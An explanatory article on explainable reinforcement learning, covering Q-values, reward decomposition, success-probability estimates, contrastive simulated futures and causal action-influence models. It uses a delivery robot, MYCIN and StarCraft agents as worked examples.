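# How reinforcement learning agents answer questions about their decisions

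## Why is it hard for a reinforcement learning agent to say why it acted?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that earn the most reward over time. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go and Atari games, control robots and recommend drug treatments. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is research on making these agents' behaviour understandable to people. Much of it concerns questions a person might ask an agent about why it did something, why it did not do something else, or what it would do if circumstances changed. Training gives the agent numbers for selecting actions but no reasons for them, so the answers to these questions have to come from somewhere else.

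Even an agent's designers can struggle to explain why it acted. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised the commentators and its opponent, Lee Sedol, with the 37th move of their second game. According to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021), the DeepMind researcher David Silver reportedly had no insight into the move until he had gone through the program's calculations. Most people who will deal with such agents cannot examine their calculations in this way.

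### A robot at a junction

Imagine a robot that delivers parcels inside a building and reaches a junction where it can take either a long, dry corridor or a short, wet one to its destination. The state is the description of the situation that the robot uses to choose its next action. Here it consists of the robot's position, its load and its sensor readings of the floor. The available actions are to take one corridor or the other. After each action, the robot receives a reward and enters a new state. In this example, the designers award points for a delivery, subtract a few for time spent and subtract more for a slip. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

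To choose well, the robot must consider rewards beyond the next one. Many agents do this by learning Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count a little less. At the junction, the long dry corridor has a Q-value of 6.2 and the short wet one has a Q-value of 5.2, so the robot takes the long one.

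The way an agent arrives at these numbers accounts for much of the trouble. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm that Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, the agent corrects its estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ the new state, max Q(s′, a′) the value of the best action available there, and α the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate for the wet corridor is 5.5 at some point during training. The robot enters it, skids and receives a reward of −2, and the best action in the next state is worth 5.0. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, the bracket comes to −2 + 4.5 − 5.5 = −3, and the estimate drops by 0.3 to 5.2. The robot keeps no other record of the skid, and a crate across the corridor would have produced the same 5.2 if it had led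 to the same reward and a next state of equal value.

If a person asks why the robot went the long way round, "its Q-value was higher" is true but useless, because the policy always picks the action with the highest Q-value, so the same answer fits every choice the trained robot makes, sensible or foolish. The person wanted to know what was wrong with the short corridor, and the two Q-values, 6.2 and 5.2, are in units that mean nothing outside the training set-up. One remedy is to split each Q-value into parts, such as time and slipping, before training starts. In large problems a neural network computes the Q-values, which makes it even harder to trace where they came from, and some agents learn a policy directly and have no Q-values to compare.

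### What a stored rule could answer

Expert systems, which reasoned with rules supplied by human specialists, could already answer "why" in the 1970s. The best known was MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, is a revised version of a 1977 paper and reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN prompts the doctor to enter whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN prints its interpretation of the doctor's question, followed by Rule 037 in English. Earlier steps have established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the patient did not catch it in hospital, there is strong evidence, weighted 0.8, that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN shows Rule 003,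 which uses the family to identify the organism. The command HOW shows how earlier findings were established. MYCIN cites Rule 027 for the organism's relation to oxygen and the doctor's reply to question 11 for the gram stain.

MYCIN could answer these questions simply because it kept a record during the consultation. This "history tree" had an entry for every goal, listing the rules tried and whether each had succeeded or failed. The rules were built from only about 60 basic components, each with a template for turning it into English. To answer WHY, the program found the right entry and printed the rule. To explain why it had not reached a conclusion, it looked up what had blocked the rules that would have led to it.

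An engineer can also give the delivery robot a history by logging each state and action, but each entry contains two numbers instead of a rule like the ones in MYCIN's history.

MYCIN solved only part of the problem, because it could report the rules it had followed but not why they were good ones. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, looks back on GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, and reports that the explanations did little to help them. For example, one rule forbids giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could cite the rule but could not add that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens permanent teeth, because the people who wrote the rule had left that out. It also could not explain why it considered one hypothesis before another. Often the reason was just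 that the rules ran in the order in which someone had entered them. Clancey also noticed that physicians often could not justify rules they believed and followed. An RL agent has the same difficulty, and it also cannot state the rule.

### Why methods for classifiers fall short

Most work on explaining machine learning concerns classifiers, programs that assign a label to an input such as a photograph. Each classification stands alone, so an explanation only needs to identify the parts of the input that influenced the label. The same techniques can partly explain an agent's decision, for example by showing that the floor sensor influenced the robot's choice. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) reports that saliency maps, images that highlight what mattered to a decision, are insufficient for explaining reinforcement learning because people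 draw highly subjective conclusions from them.

Such a map leaves out the consequences of the robot's actions, the earlier choices that led to them, and the robot's aims. A wet floor matters because the robot could slip some seconds later and be delayed, and an agent may take many actions before the reward for any of them arrives. Dazeley and colleagues emphasise that an agent visits a state only because of the action it took in the state before. If someone asks why a parcel came late, the relevant choice may be a turn the robot took ten minutes before the junction. People know that a classifier is supposed to get the label right, but a passer-by in the corridor may not know what the robot's reward is for, or which of several sub-goals it is pursuing.

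Dazeley and colleagues also see the chain of states as an opportunity, because the way each action leads to the next state implies something about causes. That seems right, but a log showing that one state followed another isn't enough to identify which feature of the situation was responsible. Causal models are meant to identify that feature.

### The questions people ask

The questions that XRL systems try to answer fall into a few kinds, and each demands something different.

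| Question | Put to the robot | What the answer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | Why did you take the long corridor? | The causes of the choice |
| Why not? | Why didn't you take the short corridor? | The difference between the two options |
| What if? | What would you do if the floor were dry? | A prediction for a changed situation |
| When? | When do you take the long corridor? | The range of states in which the policy selects it |
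| What are you trying to do? | What are you going down there for? | The current goal or sub-goal |

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, argues that people ask why an event happened rather than something else. The event is called the fact, the alternative the questioner has in mind is the foil, and an answer that states the difference between them is a contrastive explanation. Often the questioner leaves the foil unspoken. "Why did you take the long corridor?" may mean "rather than the short one", and then "the short one was wet" is a good answer. But it may also mean "rather than waiting for the floor to dry", and then the same answer fails, because a wet floor is as good a reason to wait as to take the detour.

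Writers often confuse foils with counterfactuals. A foil is an alternative outcome, which for the robot is taking the short corridor. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had something been different, such as "Had the floor been dry, the robot would have taken the short corridor." By supposing the floor dry, this claim identifies the wet floor as a cause.

A question is easier to answer when it contrasts what happened with an alternative, or foil. A full explanation of why the robot is in the long corridor would have to mention its battery, its map, the order for the parcel and much more. All of that applies equally to the short corridor, so an explanation of why the robot is in the long corridor rather than the short one can leave it out. Some philosophers doubt that there is always a foil. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that some questions come from curiosity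 about how a fact fits into the world, and that answering these requires an unbroken causal story. A trainee watching the robot for the first time may well want that kind of answer.

XRL papers tend to take for granted that people often ask "why". Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, present PolicyExplainer, a visual interface that answers "why", "why not" and "when" questions about an agent. They justify this choice partly by citing Lim and colleagues (2009) for the finding that people most commonly ask intelligent systems "why" and "why not". Miller describes related work by Lim and Dey more cautiously, saying that "why not" questions were common in user studies of context-aware applications.

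Newer evidence goes against the stronger version. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, showed 100 people videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions. Only 9.8% were why-questions, and 28% of those named a foil. People asked more often about what the robot had done (21.4%), what else it could do (12.6%) and how well the task had gone (10.7%). When participants rated the importance of their questions, those about how the robot would handle hypothetical difficulties and make sure it acted correctly ranked highest, and why-questions ranked second from last. Why-questions were uncommon even though the instructions asked for questions that would make the robot explain itself. However, the robots in the videos mostly completed their tasks, and people tend to ask "why" when something surprises them,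 so a robot that took an odd detour would probably prompt more why-questions. Still, the field's focus on "why" reflects researchers' interests more than a count of what users want to know.

### From question to answer

A system that answers questions about decisions has four jobs, whatever its method. It must first work out what the person is asking, which is why MYCIN restated each WHY before replying. The other three come from Miller, who describes explanation as identifying causes, selecting some of them, and then conveying the result to another person in a social process.

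Suppose a staff member asks the robot, "Why not the short way?" The system first has to work out that the question is about the decision at the junction, where the robot took the long corridor (the fact) instead of the short one (the foil). It then looks for causes: the wet floor, the penalty for slipping, the battery charge and the deadline. People rarely want a complete list and are used to hearing one or two causes, so the system leaves out the battery charge, which was the same for both routes. Finally, it puts the remaining causes into words or pictures, such as "The short corridor is wet, and slipping there would be worse than taking the detour." Probabilities alone would work less well because, on Miller's reading of the research, people find statistical statements unsatisfying without a cause.

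Miller complains that much research on explainable AI stops after finding the causes and presents a causal chain that a lay person cannot use. Language models have since made it far easier to interpret questions and word answers, so the main difficulty is now finding the causes. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without access to the robot's logs and decision process may make up an answer.

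### Where the explanation comes from, and whether it is true

One way to ensure that an explanation gives the actual causes of an action is to use a policy that people can read directly, such as a short set of rules or a small decision tree, a diagram of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. This is called an intrinsic explanation. If the robot's policy is a tree containing the test "is the floor wet?", the answer to "why" is the path through the tree, much as MYCIN's answer was the rule it had used. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied after training, often a surrogate model, which is a simpler model fitted to imitate the agent. PolicyExplainer, for example, uses a decision tree that approximates the policy. In his survey of more than 250 papers, Saulières lists 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable surrogate to an opaque one.

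Building explanations into an agent can reduce its performance. Milani and colleagues describe a method that trains a "soft" decision tree, which has gradual transitions in place of yes-or-no tests, and then converts it into an ordinary tree that performs somewhat worse. Adding an explanation afterwards doesn't affect the agent's performance, but it explains a surrogate instead of the agent itself. The surrogate learns from examples of the agent's behaviour and may be wrong in situations those examples did not cover, which are quite likely the situations people ask about.

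A surrogate that always picks the same corridor as the robot can still give the wrong reason. Suppose that cleaners in the building where the robot trained put out a yellow sign whenever they mopped, and the robot's network learned to respond to the sign. A surrogate that used the floor sensor instead would match every choice, and its explanation, "because the floor was wet", would sound plausible. But if a cleaner forgot the sign, the robot would drive into the water. The explanation was not faithful, where faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the decision.

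A plausible answer may be a good justification, since avoiding wet floors is good. Miller uses "justification" for an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the system reached it. He adds that if the purpose is to win a person's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation could sometimes be preferable. Milani and colleagues, however, discuss systems that learn from human-written explanations to produce rationales for an agent's actions, and warn that trust gained from plausible but invalid accounts is unfounded. Their position is stronger when someone has to decide whether to let the robot carry on, because a convincing but invalid explanation is most harmful when the robot is about to make a mistake.

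## What can an agent explain from the rewards it expects?

A Q-value predicts future reward, which comes from events such as a delivery, a fall or a drained battery. The robot at the junction compares 6.2 with 5.2, and each number combines the rewards it expects from such events. If a system can separate these rewards by event, it can offer the events as reasons. Several methods do this, but they differ considerably in how closely their answers follow the Q-values used to choose the action.

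### The fewest facts that justify a recommendation

*Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) presented an early method for explaining the decisions of programs that plan instead of learning. These programs used a Markov decision process, the mathematical form in which researchers usually state RL problems. It lists the states, the actions, the rewards and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. The designers supplied the probabilities, so a program could compute the best policy directly. One program recommended elective courses to students at the University of Waterloo. It took its probabilities from the records of 14,000 undergraduates and counted a reward for each degree requirement a student completed.

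The method starts from the fact that the value of a policy is a sum:

V(s₀) = Σ λ(s) · r(s)

Here s₀ is the starting state, r(s) is the reward in state s, and λ(s) is the expected number of visits to s, with later visits counting for less if there is a discount factor. Each product in the sum is a possible reason. To justify a recommendation, the program sorts the products by how much they contribute and adds them up, using the lowest possible reward for each product it leaves out, until the total exceeds the Q-value of every other action. The chosen reasons are sufficient because they prove the action is best even with those lowest rewards, and minimal because fewer reasons would not be enough.

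A template then turns each reason into English. In one example, taking two particular courses is best because it is likely to lead to six completed courses by the final term "about 0.86 times, which is as high as any other action". The wording is awkward, but the explanations are short. For the course adviser, one reason was enough in 134 starting states, and two were enough in the other 48. For a second program, which prompts people with dementia as they wash their hands, up to 19 reasons were available, but six were always enough. Explanations were longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best.

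Khan and colleagues showed 37 students three computed explanations each. In 59% of cases the student understood the explanation without further information, and in 71% it added something that helped with the decision. Students initially disagreed with the recommendation 26 times, and the explanation changed their minds in nine of those cases. Most students (65%) found explanations from human advisers easier to understand. Without being prompted, students also kept asking for contrastive explanations of why the recommended courses were better than the ones they preferred, so Khan and colleagues extended the program to show the same reasons for both options.

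### One Q-value for each kind of reward

Most RL agents have no table of probabilities from which to count visits. However, their designers often write the reward as a sum of parts and give the agent only the total. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues proposed keeping the parts separate during training. The agent learns one Q-value for each kind of reward, and these add up to the ordinary Q-value. It still takes the action with the highest total.

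Suppose the delivery robot's designers distinguish four kinds of reward. The robot then has these values at the junction:

| Kind of reward | Long corridor | Short corridor | Long minus short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 7.5 | 9.0 | −1.5 |
| Falls | −0.5 | −3.0 | +2.5 |
| Jostling people | −0.2 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Battery | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Total | 6.2 | 5.2 | +1.0 |

The delivery is worth less when the agent takes the long corridor because it comes later, so the discount factor reduces its value more. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the differences in the last column a reward difference explanation and draw it as a bar chart. Four bars are easy to read, but the reward for the video game Dota 2 had more than ten parts, so they also define a shorter answer, which they too call a minimal sufficient explanation.

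To find it, the system first adds up the disadvantages of the chosen action. The long corridor loses 1.5 on delivery and 0.4 on battery, a total of 1.9. The system then takes the advantages in order of size until their sum exceeds that total. Avoiding falls alone is worth 2.5, so the system can leave out jostling. It also looks for the disadvantages that make the selected advantages necessary. It removes the smallest selected advantage and finds the fewest disadvantages that outweigh the rest. Here that leaves no advantages, so one disadvantage is enough, and the system picks the largest, which is delivery. The answer to "Why not the short corridor?" is that the long one means a later delivery but fewer falls, and the falls matter more.

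A closer decision needs a longer explanation. If the advantage on falls were only 1.7, it would no longer outweigh the combined disadvantages of 1.9, so the explanation would have to add the 0.4 advantage on jostling. It would also list both disadvantages, because delivery and battery together would outweigh the 1.7 for falls, but delivery alone would not.

Khan and colleagues' version is stricter because it assumes the worst possible value for every reason it leaves out. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead use the values the agent predicts, on the grounds that its preference depends on them. This produces smaller explanations. Unlike a surrogate model, it also ties the answer closely to the decision, since the robot chooses by adding up the same four numbers it reports.

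The parts still have to be right, and that depends on a detail of the training. After each step, the Q-value for reward type c moves towards

r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)

where a⁺ is the action with the highest *total* in the next state. Every part therefore predicts the same future, the one the agent will pursue. An earlier method called HRA let each part assume whatever next action suited it best. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an HRA agent in a small grid containing cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure. It reached the cell directly below the treasure and then walked into a wall until time ran out. The separate values revealed the cause. The part for gold assumed that the agent would go and fetch gold later, the part for treasure assumed that it would take the treasure, and their sum made stalling look better than finishing.

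Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that, with their own rule, the parts converge to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table. They did not prove this for neural networks, but in the small grid, where they could compute the correct values, the network's errors fell almost to zero.

A larger test used Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a rocket. The game's designers had added "shaping" rewards, small rewards for things like low speed that make learning easier. Even close to the ground, where crashing should have been the main concern, the shaping rewards for speed and distance determined almost all of the agent's choices. In an HRA agent, some parts that could only be penalties had large positive values, which Juozapaitis and colleagues traced to the software that adjusts the network's weights. An ordinary Q-value would have hidden both problems.

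These discoveries are for engineers, the paper's intended audience. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends reward decomposition to actor-critic agents, which learn a policy and a value estimate side by side, and also uses it for debugging. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, a study with 124 participants, tested the reward bars on people without an engineer's expertise. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey for communications engineers, still presents reward decomposition first among its methods for explaining RL.

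### From Q-values to chances of success

An answer such as "+2.5 on falls" is of little use to a passer-by. In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) wanted robots to give answers anyone could follow, such as the chance that an action will lead to success. They estimated this chance in three ways.

One is to remember every attempt and count how often each action in each state ended in success. This gives a realistic figure, but the memory it needs keeps growing. Another is to learn the chance alongside the Q-values with a similar update rule, using 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise in place of the reward, with no discounting. The cheapest needs no extra memory, because it calculates the chance from the Q-value:

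P ≈ ½ log₁₀(Q / R) + 1

An agent can estimate an action's chance of success from its Q-value, the total reward it expects after taking that action. The system keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 and lowers it when actions have random effects. If the reward for completing the task is 1, a Q-value of 0.621 becomes an 89.7% chance of success. In a simulated task where a robot arm sorts objects, the robot could explain that grabbing an object gave it a 59% chance of success, compared with 38% for moving left.

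A reward n steps away has a Q-value of about R·γⁿ, so the formula uses the Q-value to estimate how far away the reward is. Cruz and colleagues then rescale this distance so that the curve resembles those of the other two methods. In a six-room navigation task, the formula's results were close to the counted frequencies, with a mean squared error below 0.01.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula gives a lower probability of success when the reward is further away. If an agent is certain to succeed in ten steps and γ is 0.9, its Q-value is about 0.35 of the final reward, and the formula gives it a 77% chance. The percentages also mislead when Q-values include more than the final reward. If the delivery robot earns 10 points for a delivery, its Q-values of 6.2 and 5.2 become 90% for the long corridor and 86% for the short one. A listener would take these as the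 chances of getting the parcel delivered, but they also reflect falls, jostling and the battery. The short corridor scores higher on delivery alone.

Negative Q-values are another problem because they have no logarithm. Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022), in *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, trained a simulated drone to find a mailbox and rescaled the Q-values in each state to lie between zero and the maximum reward. Near one corner of the field, the drone could report a 97% chance of success for moving left and 88% for moving right, towards the boundary. Schroeter and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that has failed to learn the task may still report high chances, because rescaling moves its best Q-values to the top of the range. The reported chance is even harder to interpret in tasks with no end. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement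 Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task* (2021) applies the formula to these tasks by taking R as the largest reward for any single step, so it is unclear what the agent would be succeeding at.

People still like the percentages. In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) recruited 228 people online and analysed the answers of 183, after excluding those who had rushed. Each participant saw a robot act and rated the usefulness of its explanation from 0 to 10. The 84 who knew little about machine learning gave Q-value explanations an average of 1.94 and percentages an average of 7.56. The 22 self-described experts gave them 7.33 and 8.36. Participants didn't have to use the explanations for anything, and the ratings can't be used to check whether a percentage such as 89.7% was correct. The trial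 does show that raw Q-values are a poor answer for most people.

### Comparing two futures

A system can describe the future it expects instead of summarising it in a number. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018), the agent simulates what would happen under its own policy and under the one the questioner has in mind, then reports the difference.

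The system needs a vocabulary first. The agent's state may be a list of coordinates and sensor readings, so the designers train small classifiers to translate states into concepts such as "next to a wall", and actions into outcomes such as "caught in a trap". They also mark each outcome as good or bad. (An ontology, an explicit account of the concepts in a domain, is another possible source for such a vocabulary.)

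The foil comes next. In van der Waa and colleagues' example, an agent crosses a grid with a forest, traps and a monster, and a user asks why it goes up and then right instead of going right to the wall and then up. The system turns the alternative into a policy by adding a bonus to the agent's Q-values:

Q_foil(s, a) = Q_agent(s, a) + Q_user(s, a)

The bonus is just large enough to make the agent choose the user's actions. It shrinks with distance from the current state, so the simulated agent gradually returns to its learned behaviour. This gives a fairer comparison than forcing the agent to follow the user's plan exactly, because the simulation shows what the agent would do after starting on the other route.

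Finally, the system simulates both policies in a model of the environment, which it may have to learn. The classifiers translate each step, and the system removes whatever the two futures share. Both futures for the delivery robot contain a delivered parcel, so the differences left are "wet floor" and perhaps "fall" for the short corridor, and "late arrival" for the long one.

When outcomes are uncertain, van der Waa and colleagues suggest following the most probable transition at each step. If the chance of a fall is one in five, the most probable future contains no fall, so the comparison leaves out the reason for the detour. A Q-value includes such unlikely disasters automatically. They mention that a system could instead keep the whole range of possible futures, but it would then have far more to describe.

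In a pilot survey, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations for the grid agent. They tended to prefer explanations of the whole strategy to explanations of a single action, and detailed explanations to sparse ones. This seems to conflict with Miller's view that people want only one or two causes. Van der Waa and colleagues caution that the best single action in this simple grid was usually obvious, so an explanation of it may have seemed trivial.

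Simulated futures also preserve the order of events, which reward decomposition loses. A fall in ten seconds and a worse one in ten minutes can contribute the same amount to a Q-value. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) addresses this by breaking down an action's expected outcomes by when they would occur.

### Recovering what training discarded

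Both reward decomposition and simulated consequences can ask a lot of the designers. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent as it is and train extra models beside it. Each of these "influence predictors" watches the agent's experience but sees only one source of reward, such as a goal or a set of stairs. It learns by the rule

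U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

which resembles Q-learning except that penalties count as positive amounts. The result measures how strongly source c makes itself felt in a given place. When a user asks "why not up?", the system simulates the agent's route and the user's, averages each influence along both, and puts the differences into a sentence. A typical answer is that the other route passes through an area influenced by dangerous blue obstacles.

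Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested this on 81 people using task prediction, in which participants predict what the agent will do next. The agent had to reach a green square on a grid, and touching objects of one colour would harm it, but participants did not know which colour. In the first of three episodes, the experimenters chose the harmful colour only after each participant had guessed the route, so that everyone guessed wrong and had something to learn. Participants then received either one of three kinds of explanation or just the correct answer, and predicted the route in two more episodes.

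| What participants received | Correct in episode 2 | Correct in episode 3 | Correct in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential explanation | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Average Q-values of the two routes | 81% | 81% | 67% |
| Heatmap of the agent's values | 79% | 79% | 63% |
| Correct answer only | 75% | 70% | 55% |

Only the difference between experiential explanations and no explanation was statistically significant. The groups had about 20 people each, and the lead over Q-values was 18 people out of 21 against 14 out of 21. Participants also found the experiential explanations easier to understand than the Q-values or the heatmap, although they did not score highest on trust. The comparison favours experiential explanations in one respect, because the task depended on knowing which colour was dangerous and they named it, while people given the other explanations had to work it out. The result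 is good evidence that people benefit from hearing about objects instead of numbers, but weaker evidence for influence predictors as the way to find those objects.

The predictors are also less directly connected to the agent's decisions than decomposed Q-values are. When Alabdulkarim and colleagues chose actions by adding the positive influences and subtracting the negative ones, their choices matched the agent's 72% of the time, and 83% of the time where at least one influence was strong. In Crafter, a more complex game resembling Minecraft, the combined predictions differed from the agent's own values by an average of only 3.13% over nine runs. However, the individual predictions can be wrong even when their sum is accurate.

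The parts in the grid experiment may be misleading. The update rule trains each predictor as if the agent will head straight for that predictor's source of reward, much like the HRA rule that left an agent pushing against a wall. For a danger, the predictor therefore estimates how soon the agent *could* run into it. The stairs would still appear as a strong influence on a robot that passes them every day with no risk of falling.

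### Where expected rewards run out

All of these methods depend on someone having divided the world into meaningful parts. If a Go program receives a reward only for winning, decomposition returns a single part. Where the reward does have parts, language models can now help to separate them. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-4.1 the code that calculates the reward and has it rewrite the code to return each component separately. A simulation then shows when each component will arrive. The paper demonstrates this on a controller for four connected water tanks. The method works on an agent that has already finished training, but it requires a simulator, and its answers describe what the policy will bring about rather than what the agent expected, which its Q-values would show.

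The rewards an agent expects can differ from those it would actually get, since Q-values can be wrong. Suppose the delivery robot fell several times in the short corridor early in training, before the building's owners replaced the floor. It may still expect falls there. "I avoided the short corridor because of falls" would then correctly explain the robot's choice, which would be useful to an engineer, but it would give a visitor a mistaken belief about the floor. Answers to "Why not?" questions are especially prone to such errors, because they concern actions the agent usually avoids and may have tried only a few times. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that the agent needs to keep exploring those actions during training for its explanations to be accurate.

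Most people would want to know why falls are likely in the short corridor, and even a perfect prediction would not explain that. The robot's value of −3.0 for falls there could be due to water, poor lighting or a loose tile. A robot that had learned to respond to the cleaners' yellow sign could have the same four values as one that responded to the wet floor. An engineer could find out what the network responds to by changing one sensor reading at a time and seeing which Q-values changed. The test would not establish that water causes falls, or that the floor would be just as slippery without the sign.

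## How does a causal model answer "why" and "why not"?

Unlike the delivery robot's Q-values, a structural causal model can show that the water in the short corridor makes the robot slip and the yellow sign does not. The model consists of variables and equations, and each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of the variables that cause it.

Three equations are enough for the corridor:

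wet = mopped

sign = mopped

slip = wet and robot in short corridor

The cleaners decide whether to mop, so "mopped" is an exogenous variable, meaning its value comes from outside the model. "Wet", "sign" and "slip" are endogenous variables because the equations determine their values. To find what would happen without the sign, we replace the second equation with "sign = no" and recalculate the rest. The robot still slips. Replacing the first equation with "wet = no" prevents the slip. Each replacement represents an intervention, a change that someone makes from outside, and we can't predict its effects from a list of correlations. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) considers only models without loops, in which the exogenous values determine all the others.

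The equations also provide a test for causes. Roughly, a set of facts is the actual cause of an event if the event would not have happened in some situation where those facts were different. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) illustrates this with a robot that fetches coffee. The user has coffee only if the robot has bought it and has reached the user, so these two facts together are the cause. An explanation consists of the causes that the listener doesn't already know. Someone who saw the robot arrive would only need to hear that it had bought coffee.

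### Arrows labelled with actions

These equations leave out the agent's decisions, or at best treat them as one more variable. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) adapts them to RL with the action influence model. Researchers usually draw a causal model as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In an action influence model, each arrow is also labeled with the action that makes it hold. The arrow from "wet" to "slip", for example, holds only when the robot takes the short corridor. A variable therefore has a separate equation for each action that influences it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) describes the result as a collection of ordinary causal models, one for each action.

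Madumal and colleagues' main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases, train armies and try to destroy their opponents. The agent has four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train an offensive unit and attack. The graph's nine variables are the numbers of workers, supply depots and barracks; the number, health and location of the agent's units; the enemy's location; and the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed.

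When the agent trains a unit, arrows run from supply depots and barracks to the number of units it has. Madumal and colleagues write the equation as

F(Aₙ.Aₘ) (S, B)

where Aₙ is the number of units, Aₘ the action of training one, S the number of supply depots and B the number of barracks. The graph ends at the destroyed units and buildings, which no arrow leaves. Madumal and colleagues define the reward variables as these end points.

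### Learning the equations from replayed experience

A person who knows the game draws the arrows, but the system learns the equations while the agent trains. At every step it saves the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It then uses randomly chosen saved steps to fit regressions, formulas that predict one quantity from others. Each saved step updates only the equations for the action it contains. If an agent with 12 workers builds a supply depot, the system adjusts its equation for how the number of workers affects the number of depots for that action, but not its equations for attacking.

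This division of labour is sensible up to a point. It's easy to say that water causes slips but hard to say how many, and the equations can be rough because the agent never uses them to choose an action. Madumal and colleagues add that data can test the assumed directions of cause and effect, but a regression can also fit a wrong arrow well. An engineer who drew an arrow from the yellow sign to slipping would get an accurate equation as long as the cleaners put the sign out whenever they mopped. Only data that included a wet floor without a sign, or a dry floor with one, would reveal the mistake.

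### Following the chain to a reward

To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the system starts with the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows until it reaches the rewards. More supply depots allow more units, and more units allow the agent to destroy more enemy units and buildings. The later links depend on later actions, since the agent still has to train the units and attack.

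A *complete* explanation gives the current value of every variable in the chain, from the head, which the action changes directly, to the rewards at the end. In a large graph this would be far too much to read, so Madumal and colleagues define a *minimally complete* explanation, which keeps only the head, the rewards and the variables immediately before the rewards.

The choice of these links is based partly on a psychological study by McClure and Hilton, cited for the view that people explaining an action should above all mention its goal. An RL agent's nearest equivalent to a goal is its reward, but a reward is only a number, so the explanation includes the variables that produce it. The head of the chain adds the immediate reason for the action.

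The StarCraft chain is too short for the minimally complete explanation to leave anything out. Yu and colleagues give a longer example, in which an agent earns rewards for new marines, a type of soldier, and builds supply depots to get them. The complete explanation lists changes in depots, money, barracks and marines over four steps. The minimally complete one includes only the prediction that the action will raise the number of marines from 0 to 6 after four steps, for a reward of 6. The shorter explanation is much easier to read, but a beginner may well wonder what supply depots have to do with marines, which the missing steps would have made clear. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that a system could choose the intermediate links according to what the listener knows, but theirs makes no assumptions about the listener.

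### Why not build barracks?

For "why not" questions, the method compares the fact with the foil. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) restates the philosopher Peter Lipton's difference condition for causal models. Under this condition, the answer should cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the events that led to the foil not occurring.

Suppose the StarCraft agent builds a supply depot and a player asks why it didn't build barracks. The system takes the current values of the variables, which Madumal and colleagues call the *actual instantiation*. It then constructs a *counterfactual instantiation*, the values that, according to the model, would have made building barracks the best choice.

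| Variable | Actual | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 12 | 12 |
| Supply depots | 1 | 3 |
| Barracks | 2 | 2 |
| Agent's own units | 22 | 22 |
| Enemy units destroyed | 10 | 10 |
| Enemy buildings destroyed | 7 | 7 |

To build a *minimally complete contrastive explanation*, the system produces a minimally complete explanation for each action, removes what the two explanations share, and adds the rewards of the action the agent took. Here the result consists of one supply depot in the actual case, three in the counterfactual case, and the goal of destroying units and buildings. A template then turns this into a sentence saying roughly that building a supply depot is more desirable, in order to have more supply depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

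The template leaves out both numbers in the comparison behind the sentence. If the explanation were "I have one supply depot, and I would have built barracks if I had three," the player would know when to expect barracks.

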